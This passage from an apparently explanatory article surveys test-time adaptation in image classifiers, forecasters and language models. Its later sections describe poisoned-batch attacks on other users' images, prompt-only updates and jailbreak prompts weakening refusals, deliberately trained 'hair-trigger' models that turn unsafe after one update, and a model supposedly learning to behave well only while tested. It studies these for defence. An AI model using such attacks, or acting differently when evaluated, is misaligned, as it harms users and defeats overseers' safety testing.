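But length doesn't fully explain the difference. Press and colleagues also ran TENT on 100 million CIFAR-10-C images, and it did not collapse there either. They conclude that tests of long-term stability need larger benchmarks such as ImageNet.

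### Small, mixed and one-class batches

Adaptation can fail on CIFAR-10-C when images arrive one at a time. *The Batch Size Can Be One* (Hwang, Oh and colleagues, 2026) reports that TENT's accuracy at the highest severity averaged 46.7% with a reset after each corruption and 15.7% without one. The same architecture scored 56.5% without adaptation in the August study.

Larger batches don't help if they contain mostly one class. Suppose a channel averages 3 for cats and 1 for dogs in clear weather, and fog adds 2 to both. A foggy batch with equal numbers of each averages 4. Subtracting this mean leaves cats at +1 and dogs at −1, just as in clear weather. But a foggy batch containing only cats averages 5, so subtracting its mean removes the difference between cats and dogs along with the effect of the fog, leaving the cats at 0, halfway between the two classes.

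When a batch mixes foggy and clear images, subtracting a single mean cannot separate foggy dogs from clear-weather cats, because both average 3. This is why recomputing the statistics barely helped on the shuffled ImageNet-C corruptions.

Two earlier methods addressed these conditions. NOTE (Gong and colleagues, 2022) was designed for streams where neighboring images tend to share a class. It adjusts how the model computes its statistics and keeps a memory of past images balanced across classes. SAR (Niu and colleagues, 2023) was designed for single-image batches, changing class proportions and mixed corruptions. It ignores unreliable predictions, favors weights that can change slightly without much effect on the loss, and restores the model if the loss falls suspiciously low.

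Hwang and colleagues compared SAR with other methods on ImageNet-C at the highest severity, one image at a time. They used a ResNet-50 with group normalization, which needs no batch statistics. These are average accuracies in percent:

| Method | Reset after each corruption, shuffled | Reset after each corruption, class by class | No reset, shuffled | No reset, class by class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
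| TENT | 24.1 | 24.9 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| EATA | 38.2 | 30.8 | 27.3 | 7.6 |
| SAR | 35.9 | 35.9 | 12.7 | 21.6 |

The weight updates, each based on a single prediction, must have caused these failures, because poor batch statistics can't explain them. Class-by-class order hurt EATA most. SAR did better in that order without resets, but its results varied widely between runs.

Whether a method fails can also depend on the random seed. In 100 runs of the fog test with different seeds, three newer methods, DeYO, ReCAP and SaTeen, fell below 5% accuracy in 66, 33 and 62 runs respectively. TENT did so in all 100, while EATA and SAR never did. One successful trial is therefore weak evidence that a method is stable.

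The paper's own method, OriTTA, uses the source model to work out where the features of each class should lie, and learns only from images whose features fall near those points. On shuffled images it scored 49.6% with resets between corruptions and 40.8% without. In the fog test it never fell below 5%.

### Inputs from unknown classes

The benchmarks so far contain only classes the model was trained on. A classifier's probabilities must add up to 100%, even for an object outside its list. If it has a class for hot dogs but none for garlic bread, minimizing entropy on a picture of garlic bread raises the probability it assigns to some wrong class. That update then carries over to pictures it could have classified correctly.

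*A Closer Look at In-Distribution vs. Out-of-Distribution Accuracy...* (Li and Shelhamer, 2026) tested SAR and three other methods on corrupted images that included unknown objects and textures. The methods struggled to classify known objects accurately while also rejecting unknown ones, and their filters let some unknown images influence the updates. As an alternative baseline, Li and Shelhamer gave each class an independent score, so all the scores could be low at once.

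### Deadlines and computing budgets

Most comparisons let a model finish adapting before the next batch arrives. *Tempora* (Sreeram, Kwon and Mascolo, 2026) tested nine methods on the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions under 16 kinds of time pressure. CMF was the most accurate method on 10 of the 15 corruptions without time limits, but it came first in only 29 of the 240 timed tests and did worse than the unadapted model in 79.

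Their strictest deadline test sends a new batch about every 40 milliseconds, roughly the time the source model needs to process one. Any batch that arrives while the model is busy may be lost, and a lost batch counts as entirely wrong:

useful accuracy = share of batches processed × accuracy on those batches

TENT needs 97 milliseconds per batch, so it processed only 41.2% of the batches. It was 40.3% accurate on those, so its useful accuracy was 16.6%, below the source model's 18.2%. Recomputing the statistics takes 41 milliseconds per batch and gave the best useful accuracy, 30.8%. When the time between batches was four times as long, the methods ranked almost the same as they did without time limits. A system that could pass missed batches to a second, unadapted model would also lose less accuracy.

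Stopping adaptation early can leave a model less accurate than if it had never adapted. When Sreeram and colleagues allowed one second of extra computing time per corruption and then froze the model, five of the six weight-updating methods fell to 0.1% accuracy. The frozen models normalized their inputs with running averages collected from only a few batches. The sixth method, SHOT-IM, kept the source model's averages and stayed at 32.2%. An operator who wants to stop adaptation safely therefore needs a saved copy of the source model, including its running averages.

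### Detecting failure without labels

Without labels, an operator can't measure accuracy to catch a decline early, and some internal signals appear too late to help. In Press and colleagues' experiments, the adapted weights grew steadily during entropy minimization, but the growth became noticeable only after accuracy had collapsed.

Predictions concentrated on a few classes are an earlier signal of collapse. On the hard level of CCC, Lim and colleagues found an absolute correlation of 0.88 between their concentration measure and accuracy. But if a model suddenly predicts only buses, it may have collapsed, or its camera may be facing a bus station. Lim and colleagues argue that false alarms matter little with their method, since extra resets improved accuracy in their test.

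OriTTA avoids part of this ambiguity by checking a stored set of images, one for each predicted class. If the current model assigns more than a quarter of them to a single class, OriTTA restores the source model. The check doesn't depend on which classes are arriving, but the stored labels come from the model's own predictions. It also detects only predictions concentrated in one class, so it could miss a model that confuses many pairs of classes but still predicts all of them.

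A statistical test has the advantage of limiting the rate of false alarms. *The Premise Is the Problem* (Han, Li and colleagues, October 2026) examined such a test for forecasting models that adapt as the true values arrive. The test ranks each new forecast error against earlier ones and places imaginary bets that the errors are changing, starting with one unit of money. It raises an alarm if the money reaches 20 units. If the errors are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, the chance of this ever happening is at most 5%.

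Forecast errors break this assumption even when nothing is wrong. Each forecast covers 96 future time steps, so consecutive forecasts share 95 target values. One unusual value affects a long run of errors, which the monitor flags as a lasting change. In a simulation with no real change, the test raised an alarm in 2 or 3 of 60 runs when forecasts shared no target values, and in 58 or 59 when their targets overlapped. On real data without added faults, a practical version of the monitor raised false alarms in all 135 runs.

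False alarms were harmful here, unlike in Lim and colleagues' test. After an alarm, the system reset its estimate of its own uncertainty and adapted faster. On weather data, this response turned a brief disturbance into runaway errors for two of the three forecasting models.

The same monitor can also miss real changes, because adaptation removes the errors that would reveal them. When Han and colleagues introduced a lasting change, the adapting model's errors soon returned to normal, while those of a frozen copy remained 14 to 17 times their usual size. A related detector raised an alarm within 960 steps in 28 of 45 runs when applied to the frozen model, but in none when applied to the adapting one. The frozen model is an imperfect reference, because its errors also set off the original betting test on data without added faults.

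An image classifier adapting without labels gives its operator even less to monitor, because the true answers never arrive. Its confidence is a poor substitute, since entropy minimization raises confidence whether or not the answers are right. The operator can count how often the adapted model disagrees with a frozen copy, but successful adaptation also causes disagreement, and without labels the operator can't tell which of the two is right. Without time limits, TENT raised accuracy from 18.2% to 42.9% in Sreeram and colleagues' tests, so the two models must have disagreed on at least 24% of the images.

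## Safety of models that change after deployment

Adaptation makes users' results depend on one another. One user's image can change how the model classifies another user's image, through either the batch statistics or a weight update.

Suppose foggy pictures of cats average 5 in some channel, foggy pictures of dogs average 3, and a normal batch of 20 pictures averages 4. If a faulty camera produces one picture with a value of 44 while the other 19 still average 4, the batch mean rises to 6. Subtracting that mean moves the cat pictures from +1 to −1, where dog pictures normally fall, even though the cat pictures themselves have not changed.

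### Poisoned batches

Wu, Jia and colleagues (2023) showed in *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation* that an attacker can make a model mislabel an unaltered image by putting malicious images in the same batch. Each trial used 10 malicious images in a batch of 200 to try to give one other image a particular wrong label. On ImageNet-C at medium severity, the attack succeeded in 92.8% to 99.5% of trials, depending on which of six adaptation methods the model used. On CIFAR-10-C, the same 5% share of malicious images succeeded in only 23% to 26% of trials.

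Attacks can also aim to raise error across a whole batch. On ImageNet-C, 20 malicious images raised TENT's error on the rest of the batch from 45.5% to 75.0%.

Their attacker knew a great deal, including the model's current weights and every other image in the batch. A malicious insider might know all this, but an ordinary user of an online service would not.

The defenses they tested mostly limit how far a batch can move the statistics. One gives the training statistics 60% of the weight, equivalent to N = 300 in Schneider and colleagues' formula for a batch of 200. Another uses only training statistics in the last few layers, where the malicious images had the most effect. Together, the two defenses cut the success rate of attacks with 20 malicious images by about half with almost no loss of accuracy, but an attacker with more images could still succeed.

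Su, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation*, argued that such strong assumptions exaggerate the risk. Their attacker knows the original source model but not its current weights, and sees only their own images and the model's answers to them. These are average error rates on other users' images, in percent, without an attack and under the most damaging of the evenly spaced attacks they tried:

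| Method | CIFAR-10-C, no attack | CIFAR-10-C, worst attack | ImageNet-C, no attack | ImageNet-C, worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 43.8 | 43.8 | 82.1 | 82.1 |
| TENT | 19.7 | 73.9 | 63.5 | 78.0 |
| SAR | 18.9 | 26.8 | 61.3 | 72.6 |
| CoTTA | 16.5 | 18.3 | 63.0 | 68.8 |
| ROID | 16.4 | 19.1 | 53.4 | 59.9 |

Under attack, TENT became much less accurate than the source model on CIFAR-10-C. The other methods in the table kept most of their advantage over the source model, especially CoTTA and ROID, which average their weights over time. On ImageNet-C, all four methods stayed more accurate than the source model. But these results are averages over many images, so they don't rule out a successful attack on one important image.

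Simple precautions protected even plain entropy minimization from attack. Su and colleagues excluded uncertain predictions, trained the model to give consistent predictions on altered copies of each image, and averaged its weights over time. On CIFAR-10-C, the model's error under their two main attacks fell from 54.1% and 73.9% to about 20%, roughly the same as without an attack. An attacker who knew about these precautions might do better.

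### Refusals after training on the prompt

Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, such as requests for help making a bomb. These refusals depend on the same weights that test-time training updates.

Antonelli, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Test-Time Training Undermines Safety Guardrails*, tested whether models still refuse harmful requests after a brief update on the user's prompt alone. For each of 50 such requests, a model took one to ten gradient steps that made the text of the request more predictable. It then wrote ten answers and returned to its original weights. Across seven models updated with LoRA, the average share of requests that received at least one harmful answer rose from 4% to 17%.

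That average uses each model's result at the number of steps where it did worst. If every model takes the same number of steps, the average is 13% after one step, 10% after two, 7% after five and 6% after ten. Qwen2.5 7B rose from 2% to 38% after one step, then fell to 4% after five.

The largest models changed little. Llama 3 70B went from 4% to at most 8%, or two more requests out of 50, and Qwen3 32B never exceeded its original 2%. The researchers did not tune the settings for either model, so better settings might have a larger effect. Training on the prompt through a commercial fine-tuning service produced no harmful answers from either of two models, one with 120 billion parameters. Prompt-only updates can weaken refusals without any harmful training examples, but the evidence for this comes mostly from small models.

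Some of the decline after more steps may come from damage to the models. Training repeatedly on one prompt can make a model echo it or produce gibberish, and the researchers counted such output as safe. This was reasonable because a standard automated judge labeled all 50 of their broken examples as harmful.

When an attacker could also influence the training examples, most refusals disappeared, even in the largest models.

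### Reinforcement learning on mixed prompts

TTRL, which rewards answers that match the majority, seems to do little damage to refusals when it runs only on mathematics. In *Amplification Effects in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Khattar, Rashid and colleagues (2026) used it to train five models of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters on AMC competition problems. They measured how often each model gave harmful answers to three sets of jailbreak prompts, which are worded to get past refusals. The rate changed by six percentage points or less in 14 of the 15 combinations of model and prompt set, and fell from 35% to 5% in the other.

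A deployed model would receive a mixture of requests. When the researchers added jailbreak prompts to the mathematics problems, harmful answers to similar prompts became rarer in 13 of the 15 combinations and more common in one, where they rose from 82% to 94%. They conclude that TTRL amplifies whichever behavior already dominates, whether that is refusal or compliance.

Their results support the first half of this better than the second. In three combinations, the model initially gave harmful answers to most of the prompts. The rate of harmful answers rose to 94% in one of these, but fell from 90% to 88% in another and from 74% to zero in the third.

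The way the program counts votes may explain this. It takes the end of each response as the answer, and refusals tend to end alike, while harmful responses end in many different ways. If three of ten responses refuse in the same words and the other seven comply with seven different endings, the refusal wins the vote and TTRL rewards it. The apparent gain in safety thus depends partly on how the program extracts answers, and a different method could change it.

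Adding jailbreak prompts also reduced the benefit for mathematics in all 15 combinations. Llama 3.2 3B's mathematics score rose from 22.0% to 31.5% when the model adapted on mathematics problems alone, but fell below its starting point, to between 18.1% and 21.7%, when jailbreak prompts were mixed in. Some models had learned stock responses, such as calling a problem a classic and answering 0.

When Khattar and colleagues added 50 harmless instructions instead of jailbreak prompts, the rate of harmful answers rose by 2 to 16 points in all five models. They suggest that rewards for following instructions also made the models more willing to follow harmful ones. Prompts designed to exploit the reward had a stronger effect on some models, and a filter that rewarded only numerical answers did not stop these prompts.

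### Safety tests before an update

Developers test the safety of one set of weights before release. After release, an episodic method uses a different set for each request, while an online method can move the weights further from the tested ones with every batch.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) gives the example of a coding assistant that learns from its users. Some users object when it refuses a request, and many of those who object have a legitimate reason, such as authorized security testing. The assistant learns that users who object usually deserve help, and it gradually refuses less often. The original test of its refusals then no longer describes how it behaves, even though nobody attacked the assistant.

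*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* (2026), an essay on language-model agents, suggests that it may be impractical for testers to recreate months of accumulated experience before release. It argues that the risks of continual learning are much greater when an agent can drift arbitrarily far from the tested version and stores what it learns in a form that people can't read. Written notes are easier to inspect and delete than changes to the weights.

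*Hair-Trigger Alignment* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, 2026) proves that no amount of questioning before release can show that a model will remain safe after an update, because two networks can give identical answers to every question and still react differently to the same update.

A network with two weights shows how. Its output is w₂ · w₁ · x. In model P both weights are 1, while in model Q, w₁ = 10 and w₂ = 0.1, so both models return exactly what they receive. Now train each for one step on the input 1 with a target of 1.5, using half the squared error and a step size of 0.1. Each weight changes by 0.1 · 0.5 times the other weight:

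P: 1.05 · 1.05 = 1.10

Q: 10.005 · 0.6 = 6.00

Model P moves a little toward the target, while model Q overshoots it by a factor of four. In a larger network, someone can choose the weights so that one harmless update makes the network produce a particular forbidden answer. The proof also shows that the number of such hidden answers can grow in proportion to the number of spare weights.

Bakman and colleagues then trained language models to behave this way. They updated each model once on 32 ordinary instructions, or on grade-school mathematics problems instead. These are the results for Llama 3.2 3B, in percent:

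| Model and measure | Before update | After instructions | After mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model: safe answers to harmful requests | 97.5 | 97.3 | 97.5 |
| Fragile model: safe answers to harmful requests | 95.4 | 8.5 | 92.3 |
| Ordinary model: correct trivia answers | 58.8 | 58.2 | 57.8 |
| Fragile model: correct trivia answers | 54.9 | 6.2 | 54.9 |

The researchers trained one fragile model for safety and another for honesty, which they measured with the trivia questions. A third revealed none of a set of private facts before the update on instructions and all of them afterward.

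They deliberately trained this fragility into the models, and they don't claim that it commonly arises in normal training. The ordinary models remained stable, which doesn't contradict the erosion that Antonelli and colleagues found, because the models in that study trained on the harmful request itself, and one harmful answer in ten was enough to count. The fragility matters most to someone who adapts a model from an untrusted source. Testing the model after a trial update would help, but only if the trial resembles the updates the model will receive in use. A trial with mathematics problems would have missed most of the failures in the table.

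### Resets, drift limits, logs and re-testing

Resetting the model after every request stops one user's update from reaching the next user, but it cannot prevent harm within a request. Antonelli and colleagues reset their models after every request and still found weaker refusals. Resets also cannot protect against a poisoned batch if the malicious images change the statistics used to classify that batch. Less frequent resets, such as RDumb's, leave time for one user's inputs to affect others.

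The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative proposes limiting drift and repeating safety tests whenever a model moves too far from the version that passed. However, it is difficult to choose how to measure drift. In the hair-trigger experiments, a single gradient step undid the safe behavior. Keeping most of the weights fixed is not enough either, because the LoRA updates that weakened refusals changed only small added matrices.

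Experiments on ordinary fine-tuning suggest that preserving a model's behavior protects safety better than restricting changes to its weights. In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) trained a safety-tuned Llama 2 7B on 5,000 harmless mathematics problems. The model then gave harmful answers to 66.0% of harmful requests. A penalty for changing the weights most important to safety lowered this rate only to 44.8%. Mixing in 250 stored safety examples, and training the model to keep its original outputs on them, lowered it to 0.5%. Mathematics accuracy with the second method was 22.0%, compared with 24.8% without any protection.

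This protection makes the model less useful. In a related test, where a tenth of the training data was harmful, the model with stored examples refused 14.4% of harmless requests that looked dangerous, compared with 1.3% for the unprotected model. Alssum and colleagues trained for three passes over a fixed dataset, so their experiment doesn't show whether stored examples would work as well with a few steps on a single prompt. The extra training would also delay each answer in that setting.

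Update logs, another of the Oxford proposals, would help investigators work out which inputs changed a model, but they wouldn't prevent harmful updates. For episodic adaptation, a useful log would need enough information to rebuild the temporary model that produced each answer. This would usually mean storing users' prompts, which creates a privacy problem.

Repeated testing addresses the problem more directly, but a full safety evaluation after every update would be far too slow. Antonelli and colleagues propose a quicker check, in which the provider keeps a private set of harmful questions and answers and tests whether an update has made those answers more predictable to the model. In tests on four models, the check flagged every update made with harmful examples and at most 2% of those made with harmless ones. An attacker who guessed the private set could probably evade the check. The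 researchers also did not test it on the weaker erosion of safety caused by prompts alone.

A model that learns from everything it receives can also learn from tests. It might learn to recognize them and behave better only while being tested. Running the tests on a separate copy with updates switched off would avoid this.

### The risks of a frozen model

Freezing the weights does not make a model safe under distribution shift. In Su and colleagues' ImageNet-C experiments, the unadapted model made more errors than any of the adapted models did under attack. Frozen language models can also be vulnerable to jailbreaks. Before any adaptation, Llama 3 8B gave harmful answers to 90% of one of Khattar and colleagues' prompt sets.

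A frozen model's failures are repeatable, so testers can find one, fix it and check the fix. One user's input also cannot create a new failure for somebody else. For an image classifier facing severe corruption and few attackers, the gain in accuracy from adaptation may justify giving up these advantages. The case for adaptation is weaker for a public chatbot, where strangers supply many of the inputs and the update may add little to the quality of the answers.

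### Current practice and regulation

These questions mostly do not yet apply to the large chatbots. In December 2025, the legal scholar Wilf-Townsend wrote in *When AI Models Can Continually Learn* that no laboratory had released a general-purpose model that updates itself through everyday use. The closest commercial example he gave was the coding company Cursor, which updated its Tab model several times a day. In May 2026, Antonelli and colleagues knew of no service dedicated to test-time training, although customers could perform the same updates through fine-tuning services.

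Some existing rules assume that a model is finished when it is released. Wilf-Townsend notes that parts of the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. A model that gains abilities through use could become more dangerous than its training compute indicates. Responsibility is also harder to assign when a model changes after release. If an insurance agent's everyday use gradually teaches a model to discriminate against some clients, the agent caused the change, but the developer is better able to detect and prevent it.

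Some regulations already allow for planned changes. Under the EU AI Act as adopted in 2024, a high-risk system that keeps learning does not need a new assessment for changes that its provider specified in advance and documented at the initial assessment. Since the end of 2022, US law has allowed similar planned changes to medical devices under a predetermined change control plan, which describes the changes and how the maker will test them. The Food and Drug Administration reviews the plan together with the device. To use such a plan for test-time adaptation, a maker would probably have to test the updating method on many different streams of inputs, because it can't list the resulting models in advance.
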